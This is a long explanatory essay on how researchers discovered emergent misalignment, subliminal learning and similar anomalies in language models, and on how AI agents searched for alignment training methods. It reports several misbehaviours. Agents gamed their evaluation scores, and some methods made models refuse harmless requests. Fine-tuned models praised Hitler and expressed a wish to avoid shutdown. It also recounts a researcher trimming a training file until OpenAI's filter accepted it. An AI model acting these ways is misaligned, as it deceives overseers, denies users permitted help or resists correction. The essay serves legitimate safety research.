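In the autumn of 2024, Jan Betley and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, were testing whether language models can describe habits they picked up in training. They had trained one model on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), this model described its approach to decisions as "bold", although words like "risk" did not appear in the training data. The team submitted a paper to a conference with a 1 October deadline. They then decided to strengthen it with more experiments before publishing it online, and they had a backlog of failed ones to return to.

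One of these came from an experiment that was meant to fine-tune GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on answers to programming requests that contained security holes the user hadn't asked for, and then test whether the model could report that its code was unsafe. Betley explains in *finding emergent misalignment* that the experiment had failed because OpenAI's automatic filter rejected the training file. He deleted examples that looked suspicious, including some with variable names like "evil_payload". He then had GPT-4o rate how suspicious each remaining example would look to a layman, and searched for the cut-off that kept the most examples while still passing the filter. The final file had 6,000 examples.

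The experiment now worked, and the model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100. While trying the model out by hand, Betley also asked how aligned it was with human values. The question wasn't part of the experiment, and he writes that he doesn't know why he asked it. The answers were much lower than the original model's. When he told Anna Sztyber-Betley, his wife and a computer scientist, she suggested asking for a napalm recipe. The model refused. They then asked for its three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some tries it gave a clearly misaligned answer.

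Betley thinks the team was very lucky to find the effect. The final wording of the "three thoughts" question gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone asking it ten times would have a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The effect is very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a slightly stricter filter at OpenAI would probably have hidden it. The insecure code experiment was also a low priority, and Betley got to it only because the other additional experiments took so long.

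Repeating the planned experiment a thousand times would not have revealed the misalignment, because its score measured only whether the model could describe its code. Asking each model a wider range of questions would have revealed it. When the team later asked the insecure-code model 48 preselected general questions, about 6% of its answers were misaligned. At that rate, asking each question once would have produced at least one misaligned answer about 95% of the time. Each of these answers was easy to recognise as harmful on its own, even without a benchmark. A research agent could ask every model it trains such questions with very little extra compute, and without needing a specific reason to ask them.

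In this case, taking many varied measurements of each model could have replaced Betley's luck, but doing more runs scored on the original question could not. Somebody would still have had to take a few bad answers seriously when most were normal.

### Checking that the model wasn't simply broken

Owain Evans, who leads Truthful AI, was sceptical at first. He said in a podcast interview (Filan, 2025) that heavy training on a narrow task can make a model incoherent on everything else, and some of its random answers would then sound evil by chance. The team therefore compared the insecure-code model with several others.

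| Model | Misaligned answers to open-ended questions |
|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Almost none in thousands of samples |
| Trained on insecure code | 20% on eight selected questions, 6% on the 48 chosen in advance |
| Trained on secure code, with nearly identical requests | About 1–2% at most |
| Trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for a security class | Mostly gone |
| Trained to comply with harmful requests (jailbroken) | Very low |

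The secure-code model showed that training on code was not enough to cause the effect. Learning to write vulnerabilities was not enough either, since the model whose users had asked for insecure code had learned to write the same kind. The effect seemed to depend on the assistant deceiving someone. Comparison with the jailbroken model showed that the team had not rediscovered a familiar fault, because that model helped with dangerous requests but rarely volunteered malicious opinions, while the insecure-code model did roughly the reverse. The insecure-code model's score on a general knowledge test also fell only slightly, so training had not wrecked the model.

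The higher of the two headline rates comes from eight questions that the researchers picked after seeing that they produced interesting behaviour, so 6% is the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves on general questions. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to produce sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The result was less clear-cut, because the misalignment appeared only when the test questions had a similar form to the training data.

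Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) call the finding in *Emergent Misalignment* "a coincidental discovery". Evans dates the discovery to November 2024, and the paper came out in February 2025, so checking the result and writing it up took about three months.

Before publishing, the team also tested whether the result was as surprising as it seemed. They gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans calls it "a little survey", so it can't show what the whole field believed, but it is better evidence than people's recollections. *on emergent misalignment* collects reactions from people who called the result obvious after seeing it. Another commenter had made a prediction beforehand,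 but only that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably, and he admitted that the result still surprised him.

### What volume added after the first sighting

Once researchers knew that narrow training could have such broad effects, they could repeat the experiment with other data and models. By June 2025, researchers at Imperial College London had trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Quanta Magazine reports that these models gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time, and more coherently than those in the original experiment. Later work has found similar rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) put 168 questions to models trained on medical, financial and sports data, eight times each, and found misaligned answers in 27–35% of cases.

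The same month, OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reported the same effect in models trained on bad advice in eight subjects, from health to car maintenance. Models also became misaligned when the researchers rewarded wrong answers in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score instead of from sample answers. Because a score carries much less information than a written answer, the researchers suggest that training was activating something already present in the model.

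They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate components, many of which match a recognisable concept. Theirs had 2.1 million components. The search went as follows:

1. Run the same prompts through GPT-4o before and after the harmful training, and measure how much each component's activity rises.
2. Keep the 1,000 components that rise most.
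3. Boost each of these artificially in the original GPT-4o, and keep those that produce the most misaligned answers without making the model incoherent. Ten remained.
4. Work out what each of the ten represents from the texts that activate it most, partly by hand and partly with another model's help.

The component with the strongest effect corresponded to what the researchers called a "toxic persona". Boosting it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the harmful models. This is close to the ideal screen in the earlier calculations, since only ten candidates out of 2.1 million needed close reading. But nobody could have run this search in 2023, because two of its steps depended on already knowing about the fault. The researchers chose prompts that would bring out misalignment and ranked components by how much misalignment each one caused.

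Four months after the original paper, the leading explanation was that training on harmful answers shifts the character the model plays, and that a malicious character writes bad code and also gives bad advice. Later experiments by Betley and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained base models, which have not been trained as assistants, on insecure code. When the prompt labelled the speaker as an assistant, 58% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% when it labelled the speaker as a second user.

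The largest follow-up, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), found that the effect was less widespread than it had seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein collected more than a million responses from GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 prompts in place of the original eight questions. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it consistently when the training was repeated with a different random seed. Both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Three others showed it on one of the two seeds. A team that had tried the experiment only once, on a small open model, would most likely have found nothing.

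They also saved copies of each model during training, and found that misalignment appeared late. On average, the last copy without significant misalignment had learned 93% of the coding task, which suggests that developers could often avoid the problem by stopping training early. This may be too optimistic, because a copy counted as safe if its difference from a model trained on secure code was not statistically significant, and that test can miss a small effect. There were also only seven cases, and in two of them stopping early meant losing 13% and 25% of what the model would have learned. Evans told 80,000 Hours, a podcast and careers organisation, that other narrow datasets do cause misalignment in weaker models.

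More data has complicated the explanation. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answers from models trained on unpopular aesthetic tastes (54 of 918 coherent answers) and on scatological ones (47 of 1,039), neither of which involves harming anyone. Evans suggests that recommending the worst films may be how a bad character behaves when discussing films. That could be right, but an explanation this flexible is hard to test. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* has since added a complementary account, reporting that the component that weakened most in misaligned models was associated with the kind of explanatory text a helpful assistant writes.

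More than a year and a half after the discovery, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still calls it an open question why narrow training generalises so broadly. The rival accounts make different predictions, but each is based on a different combination of data, models and training set-ups, so nobody can test them against one another. Many more experiments would help only if they were designed to distinguish between the accounts.

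Running many experiments therefore helped far more after the effect was first seen than before. It showed which data and models produce the effect, corrected an early overgeneralisation and suggested ways to prevent the problem. It did less to explain the effect. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because many more people were working on the question after February 2025 than before, and they would have made progress even with few experiments each. But they mostly varied a known experiment and scored it with a known test, and agents can already do much of that.

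The first finding also led researchers to look for other surprises. Evans's team wondered whether data with nothing bad in it could make a model misaligned. They trained a model on 90 harmless facts, such as a favourite composer, that together fit only Adolf Hitler. The model began to give its name as Hitler and to express his politics. Evans says the team adjusted the set-up until it worked, so they were setting out to demonstrate a hypothesis. The result is useful to anyone who hopes to make training data safe by filtering out bad examples.

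### Owls, numbers and old names for birds

In 2025, researchers including Evans reported something at least as strange, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give one model, the teacher, a trait such as an obsession with cats, and have it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes acquires the trait. In a version with owls, the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, even though researchers had filtered out any numbers that might be associated with owls.

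The researchers ruled out the obvious error, a hidden meaning in the numbers, by changing the student model. The trait passed readily between models derived from the same base model, but not between unrelated models, such as from a GPT model to a Llama model. Both would have learned the same cultural associations from the internet, so a coded reference to owls should have worked on either. The researchers also reproduced the effect in tiny networks that recognise handwriting. Evans's explanation is that a model's preferences and its choice of numbers are entangled in its weights, so training a closely related model to match the numbers also shifts that model's preferences. He adds that nobody really knows why they are entangled.

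Even that account may be incomplete. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Its experiments use open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which also makes the original results on GPT models harder to explain.

Evans describes the effect to 80,000 Hours at length but doesn't say how the team found it, so the case doesn't show whether luck played a part. Reading the training data would not have revealed the effect, because a person or agent could have gone through every line and seen only digits. As with insecure code, the effect became visible when someone asked the model about a subject with no apparent connection to its training.

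The same group did find another oddity by accident, while investigating some other strange results. They had trained a model on about 200 questions and answers that used nineteenth-century names for birds. The model then began to behave as if it were living in that century, naming the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressing the period's views about women. The effect appears in some models and not others, and the researchers are still trying to find out why.

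Two accidental discoveries by one small group could mean that its members are unusually good at noticing surprises. They also train models on odd, narrow datasets and then question them about unrelated topics, a practice that other researchers could copy or hand to agents.

### Searches that began with a list

Two earlier projects deliberately looked for surprises. In one, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), a language model wrote the test questions, which people had previously had to write themselves. The project produced 154 sets of questions on subjects such as political views, flattery and the desire for power. Crowdworkers who checked samples agreed with 90–100% of the labels. The researchers then tested models that differed in size and in how much they had been trained on human ratings.

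Some of the results were unwelcome. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's own opinion back to them, and training on human ratings, which developers use to make models behave better, made models express a stronger desire to avoid being shut down. Of all these histories, this is the best evidence that running many tests can help find a behaviour before anyone has observed it. The sweep was automated and broad, and other researchers went on to study its findings on sycophancy. However, people had decided beforehand which behaviours to ask about. The surprise was in the direction of the trends, which a program can detect. The sweep would have missed any behaviour that wasn't on the list, however many questions the model wrote.

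The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Each entrant submitted a set of test questions, a plot of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them, and an argument that the task mattered. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the organisers offered up to ten prizes of $5,000, five of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. They held two rounds so entrants could see results on other models and improve their submissions.

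The contest produced eleven tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) summarises analysts' finding from these tasks that larger models can use their extra capacity to imitate undesirable patterns or follow misleading cues. But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested still larger models and found that performance began to improve again on six of the eleven tasks. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the decline level off or reverse on all eleven.

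The contest was still useful, since a trend that reverses is also worth knowing about. But it shows that collecting anomalies is different from understanding them. A prize can attract many examples of a pattern that somebody has already named, and the organisers also asked entrants to explain why each example mattered. If an agent had submitted a thousand tasks with falling curves, the judges would still have had to decide whether each one was important.

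### Two copies of a model left to talk

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model in 2025, describes an experiment in which researchers connected two copies of the model and let them talk without an assigned topic. Nearly all of the conversations turned to consciousness, and many went on to expressions of gratitude, spiritual language and eventually near silence. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

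No existing score measured spiritual language in conversations between copies of a model, but the pattern was obvious to anyone who read a few of them. Once the researchers had a name for it, they could easily measure it by counting themes and words across 200 conversations. The pattern also appeared in about 13% of automated tests that gave the model a specific task or role, so the open-ended set-up was unlikely to be the only cause. There is still no established explanation, and it is less clear than in the other cases how the finding should change anyone's beliefs.

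More experiments helped here mainly because the conversations were unconstrained and somebody read them. Anthropic was also looking at this generation of models more closely than at earlier ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first family to undergo a live alignment assessment during training, and that the assessment revealed several problems. Auditing agents such as Anthropic's Petri can now hold and read large numbers of conversations of this kind.

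### The cases compared

| Case | What researchers were running | Scale | Did they seek it? | How it came to light | Main check against error | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | A test of whether a model can describe its own insecure code | One model from a backlog of failed experiments | No | An unplanned question asked by hand | Models trained on altered data | Leading account in four months, still disputed |
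| Subliminal learning | Training a student on a teacher's numbers | Unknown | Unknown | Questions unrelated to the training data | Students from a different base model | Partial, and disputed within a year |
| Model-written evaluations | An automated sweep of listed behaviours | 154 sets of questions | The behaviours, yes; some of the trends, no | Scores compared across models | Crowdworkers checked the questions | The sweep measured the trends without explaining them |
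| Inverse Scaling Prize | A public contest | Two rounds, eleven tasks | Yes | Entrants' plots of score against model size | Tests on further models | Partial; six trends later reversed |
| "Spiritual bliss" | Open conversations between two copies of a model | 200 conversations in the count | No | Reading transcripts | The pattern recurred in separate tests | None established |

The organised searches were the largest, and they found instances of things that somebody had already described. The two discoveries that researchers clearly weren't looking for came from modest numbers of experiments, and each case involved an open-ended question or conversation. Five cases chosen for contrast can't establish a rule. They also can't give a rate of discovery per experiment, because nobody knows how many similar experiments produced no surprise, or produced one that nobody noticed.

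Missed anomalies rarely leave a record, but there are signs that they are common. Evans told Filan that emergent misalignment wasn't hard to discover and might already have been possible to demonstrate in the original GPT-4. If he is right, researchers and companies fine-tuned capable models for well over a year without anyone reporting it. He gave 80,000 Hours a more recent example, involving the "helpful-only" versions that AI companies keep of their models. These versions comply with every request, and *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes them as important for testing dangerous capabilities that ordinary models refuse to show. Some of Anthropic's had malicious tendencies of their own that the people using them for research had not noticed, although the models had presumably produced a great deal of output by then.

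Discoverers may also exaggerate the role of luck. Betley lists the steps that could have gone differently, but he also points out that a colleague might have asked the model a similar question later. A discovery that could have happened in many ways will look improbable to someone who considers only the way it did happen. The effect is several times stronger with medical data, so another team might well have come across it within months.

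Most importantly, people did nearly all the noticing in these cases, because the cases predate agents that could plan and run whole experiments. These histories show that an unplanned question can matter more than many planned runs, but we can't tell from them whether an agent in Betley's place would have asked that question or thought the answer worth mentioning.

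## Experiments in which agents search for alignment training methods

By 2026, agents could plan and run whole experiments, and researchers at Anthropic had begun to give them alignment problems. In the main published studies, the agents look for better ways to train a model, and a program scores every attempt. These conditions suit the brute-force view because the agents can tell whether they are making progress. The studies also record what agents do with hundreds of attempts, which gives some idea of how they would search without a score.

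### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

In the April 2026 study, Wen and colleagues had their agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. A strong student model with four billion parameters learned from the often mistaken answers of a weak teacher model with half a billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

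PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's. For example, if the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem, each in an isolated computing environment. They could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR. Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others, and then chose its own ideas and experiments.

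Two human researchers scored 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents reached 0.97 at a total cost of about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge made their test set more like practice material.

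The vague suggestions improved results considerably by keeping the agents' ideas varied. According to Anthropic, a second team that worked without them finished with a PGR far below 0.97, though still almost three times the human figure. In early trials, agents did worse with more detailed guidance, both when the researchers prescribed a fixed workflow and when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that were free to change course could drop such ideas after a small first test.

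In this research, people chose the directions, picked a problem with a clear measure of success, built the tests, and threw out the results that agents had obtained by gaming those tests. In *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) regards the choice of directions as the only meaningful human contribution, which leaves out much of this work. He says the real question is when machines will be able to propose their own directions effectively.

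The researchers then tried two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and coding, where they could adjust settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's own first guesses, which were much poorer for code.

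A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, raised the score by half a point, which is within the range of random error. Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical post says it scored 0.78 on the original task, so the best method may not have been tested. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting the large model's own preferences was too crude. A single failed trial of one idea is weak evidence. They also give a more general warning, which has better support: the agents were very good at exploiting patterns peculiar to one dataset, and on mathematics and coding some of these tricks even passed tests on unfamiliar data.

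### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, turned to problems that developers already try to fix in their products. The ten failures included sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks, power seeking and hallucination. For each one, the researchers chose a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, that still had plenty of room to improve. The search for a fix then went as follows:

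1. Four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before it sees any results, so that it can't change its reasoning afterwards.
3. A monitoring agent reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark questions or copies answers from a stronger model.
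4. The research agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and adds the result to a leaderboard that all five agents can read.
6. The agents start again with a new proposal, and continue for up to 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

A method's score on each benchmark is the percentage by which it closes the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third gets an overall score of zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%.

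This rule proved important. One team worked with a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. Three more teams each worked with a single jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods produced almost no average change on jailbreak benchmarks the teams hadn't seen. Some methods got high scores by making the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests.

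The agents did much better when they had several benchmarks to satisfy. Anthropic reports that their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The selected methods nearly always beat the untrained model in audits with Petri, a tool that has another model improvise conversations meant to provoke the failure. The methods also kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

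This is stronger evidence of transfer than the April study offered, but the transfer is still fairly narrow, because the researchers chose hidden benchmarks that tested the same mechanism as the visible ones. For instance, a method for reducing lying under pressure did not have to work on a model that had been told to lie. The fixes for all ten failures also lowered scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The check on general ability would usually catch only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points.

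Chen and colleagues also ran a trial on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, tested more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released model. The result suggests that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, which is harder than fixing small models. But Sonnet optimised its score on the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge the result. The audit covered only the ten failures, and the researchers caution that the finding does not extend directly to alignment as a whole.

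As in the April study, some agents tried to game their scores, and a monitoring agent searched the records of their work for such attempts.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures. For all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processors, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

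An agent whose first method scored zero could propose another, but the human researchers could not see a score, revise their idea and try again. This was a serious handicap because an idea got zero if it failed to improve even one benchmark or did too much damage to general ability. A small adjustment might have raised some of these scores above zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, and they think the result supports having agents find promising methods and people refine them.

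Anthropic's summary makes the difference look larger by comparing the 85% of the deception gap closed by the agents with the 20% closed by people. The 20% is the average of the human proposals, while the 85% is an average over the best results of several agent runs. The summary also states that the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that the best human idea closed well over half of the gap. That idea had the same core as the agents' winning method, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agents' advantage on deception may therefore come more from refinement than from a better basic idea.

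The agents' figure for each failure also probably overstates how well the method works, because it is the best of roughly 150 scores. Every score includes some random error, and the method that ranks first is likely to have had favourable errors.

Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random error, with a standard deviation of 4 points. That is a plausible amount of noise for a handful of benchmarks with around 200 questions each. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected size of the largest one, in standard deviations, is

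E[max] = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where n is the number of methods, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. For 150 methods this comes to about 2.6, so the winner would look about 10 points better than it really was. The best of four human ideas would benefit from the same bias, but only by about one standard deviation.

The bias shrinks when the methods differ in true quality. Suppose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, on top of the same 4 points of error. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8, and the highest of 150 scores should be 28 points above average. Random error accounts for 16/116 of the variance, and so for about 4 of those 28 points, while true quality accounts for the other 24. In this example, trying 150 methods is well worth the effort, even though the winning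 score is somewhat exaggerated.

Testing the winning method again on fresh data removes the bias. Chen and colleagues did this with the hidden benchmarks and audits, but those tests compared the agents' methods with the untrained model. Their comparison with people used the benchmarks that the agents had spent hours trying to improve their scores on. Researchers with the same number of attempts might therefore have done as well, as one critic suggested about the April study. A study could test this by letting researchers use the score to revise their ideas, or by comparing their first ideas with the agents' first ideas.

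### How long the gains continue

If running many experiments can make up for weaker judgment, results should keep improving as agents run more of them. Chen and colleagues tested this with two searches, each lasting a week, on open models of 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each search used twelve agents with eight graphics processors apiece. The agents had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and their results were scored on a scale where 100 would mean eliminating the whole gap for all ten.

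On the smaller model, the best acceptable score was 11 after two hours, 17 after a day and 22 after a week. On the larger model, it rose from 4 after two hours to 20 after a day and 39 by the third day. The agents submitted 112 more methods over the remaining 80 hours, but none did better.

The agents could still find ways to raise the score. On the smaller model, one method reached 48 but made the model refuse more harmless requests, which the rules did not allow. Most of the rejected methods in both searches had the same fault. The agents faced a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and more attempts of the same kind did not overcome it.

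The researchers also tested whether methods that ranked higher on the leaderboard produced safer models. For two failures, they took methods from different places in the ranking and ran 100 Petri audits on each. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
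| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the improvement came between the bottom-ranked and middle-ranked methods. On deception, the top-ranked method was no safer than an average one. Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. Beyond a certain point, higher benchmark scores may not make models safer, the small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them, or safety may still be improving too slowly for this test to detect. Best-of-many bias could also be involved, since some methods reach the top of a leaderboard partly by luck. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell these explanations apart.

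Earlier work on AI capabilities had found a similar pattern. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang et al., January 2026) describes a system that turns a model's written research ideas into code, runs the code in large batches and returns the results to the model. Models worked on two tasks. The first was to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, and the second was to train a small language model to a fixed standard in less time. The models proposed 50 ideas per round for the first task and 80 for the second, over ten rounds. In each round after the first, some ideas were new and others were variations on what had already worked.

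Of the three models tested, only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better solutions as the rounds went on. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. Sonnet still had the best result in mathematics, raising accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4% by the third of its ten rounds. The best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%, but Sonnet's 0.6-point lead could easily come from taking the best of 500 scores. On the other task, Opus cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes.

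Si and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5 found better ideas by learning from earlier results than by generating the same number independently. On the training-time task, the best idea from three rounds of 80, in which GPT-5 could see how earlier ideas had done, was clearly better than the best of 240 independent ideas. So some of the success in these studies that looks like the result of brute force comes from feedback, and an agent looking for unexpected phenomena would have much less feedback.

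They then tried to train a model to propose better ideas, using reinforcement learning with the experimental results as the reward. The model's average idea improved, but its best idea did not, because the model came to rely on a few simple changes that were easy to carry out. A laboratory can discard bad ideas and benefit from a single very good one, so raising the average while reducing the variety may lead to fewer discoveries.

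The results for Opus suggest that stronger models may take longer to level off, but the agents in the week-long alignment searches used a later version of Opus and still levelled off.

### Agents settle on the same methods

The agents in the August study produced 1,601 methods but far fewer kinds of method. For sycophancy, 98% of proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers over the other. The agents mostly adopted the dominant approach in the research literature and refined it. On two failures, however, they switched to another approach partway through when it scored better.

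To measure how varied the agents' proposals were, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families and calculated the Shannon entropy of recent proposals across those families. Entropy is highest when agents use every family equally and zero when they all use the same one. Averaged over the ten failures, it stayed near half its maximum and drifted slightly down while the scores kept rising. The searches reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run.

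Thirty runs that each started from a human idea ended with scores similar to those of 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. In a separate test on jailbreaks, the researchers gave each of the five agents in some teams a different human idea. These teams began with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all the teams had fallen to about 0.4 bits, and those without any human idea scored slightly higher than the others.

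Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. This partly answers Clark's question for problems with a good score and an established literature. But all the agents had read a survey of methods, most of them invented by people, so the experiment tests only whether one more human idea at the start makes a difference, not whether human ideas are useful to the agents at all.

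It also seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a great deal. This may be because the April agents received vague directions while the August agents received finished proposals, or because the problems differed in how many approaches worked.

Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, a study of research agents on computing tasks, work out when variety is worth having. Suppose there are K possible directions, G of them are good, and nobody knows in advance which. The chance that an agent finds at least one good direction by trying C different ones is

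P = 1 − (K−G choose C) / (K choose C)

If G of K possible directions are good, trying (K/G) ln(1/δ) of them is enough to find a good one with probability at least 1 − δ. For at least a 90% chance of success, five attempts are enough if half of the directions are good, and about 46 are enough if one in twenty is good.

For a well-studied failure such as sycophancy, the literature already points to approaches that work, so agents lose little by all trying the same one. Weak-to-strong supervision had no such approach, as most earlier methods recovered only about a fifth of the gap. That would explain why variety mattered more there, though nobody has tested this. A phenomenon that nobody has imagined is likely to be even harder to find, because very few research directions would lead to it and no literature shows which ones. Convergence would therefore do the most damage in the searches where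 alignment researchers most hope for surprises.

Researchers can push agents away from the obvious methods. Chen and colleagues repeated two of the searches with a filter that let an agent train a model only if an AI judge rated its method as surprising enough. On a scale of 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The corresponding human ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure they were no more original than the unfiltered agents' winning methods.

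The effects on safety were mixed. For power seeking, the novel method matched the usual one on the benchmarks and was far safer in the audits. For sycophancy, it scored higher on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits, barely improving on the untrained model. A laboratory that looked only at the benchmarks would have chosen the wrong method for sycophancy and missed the novel method's advantage on power seeking. These were single runs, so the differences may not recur, but they suggest that methods selected by a novelty filter need testing beyond the usual benchmarks, which can miss their failures.

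### Failures that have no benchmark

All these searches began with a failure that somebody had already described and measured. "Without benchmarks," Chen and colleagues write, "AARs have nothing to hill-climb against." They are referring to failures that are new in the most advanced models, or that seemed too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test.

The two versions of their study differ slightly in how much they claim. The version on Anthropic's blog, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. The blog version also describes the benchmarks as objective, while the paper calls them "pre-specified". The paper's narrower wording is more accurate, because the experiments provide no evidence about failures that researchers have yet to characterise.

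*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that needs only a single example of unwanted behaviour to start, rather than a benchmark. The agent forms a hypothesis about what in the example provoked the behaviour, then generates more hypotheses, each at most two changes away from an earlier one. For each hypothesis, it writes harmful requests to test the model, along with similar harmless ones. It then fine-tunes the model on a mixture of these and ordinary training data, adjusting the mixture after each attempt.

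On one small model, A3 reduced the rate of sycophancy on an existing benchmark from 68% to 42% and raised a score for political neutrality from 46% to 70%. The improvements were much smaller on a second model, where A3 had to use 85% of the training data to preserve other abilities. An agent like this could shorten the time between discovering a fault and fixing it. By testing variations, it also finds new instances of the fault and shows how far the fault extends. But a person or an auditing tool has to supply the first example, and no single step of the search moves far from it.

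Agents can also help people understand why a method works. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search with different restrictions and looked at how much of the gap the agents could close:

| What the agents could change | Best share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Public training data only, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any permitted data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any permitted data, plus a term that compares the model with a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
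| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Letting the agents create data made no clear difference, while a single change to the training objective (the quantity that training tries to improve) produced most of the gain. Each row summarises at least 150 proposed methods, so few researchers would have made this comparison by hand. Running so many experiments produced some understanding as well as a higher score. However, people had to ask the question and design the restrictions, and the finding rests on one run per row with one small model.

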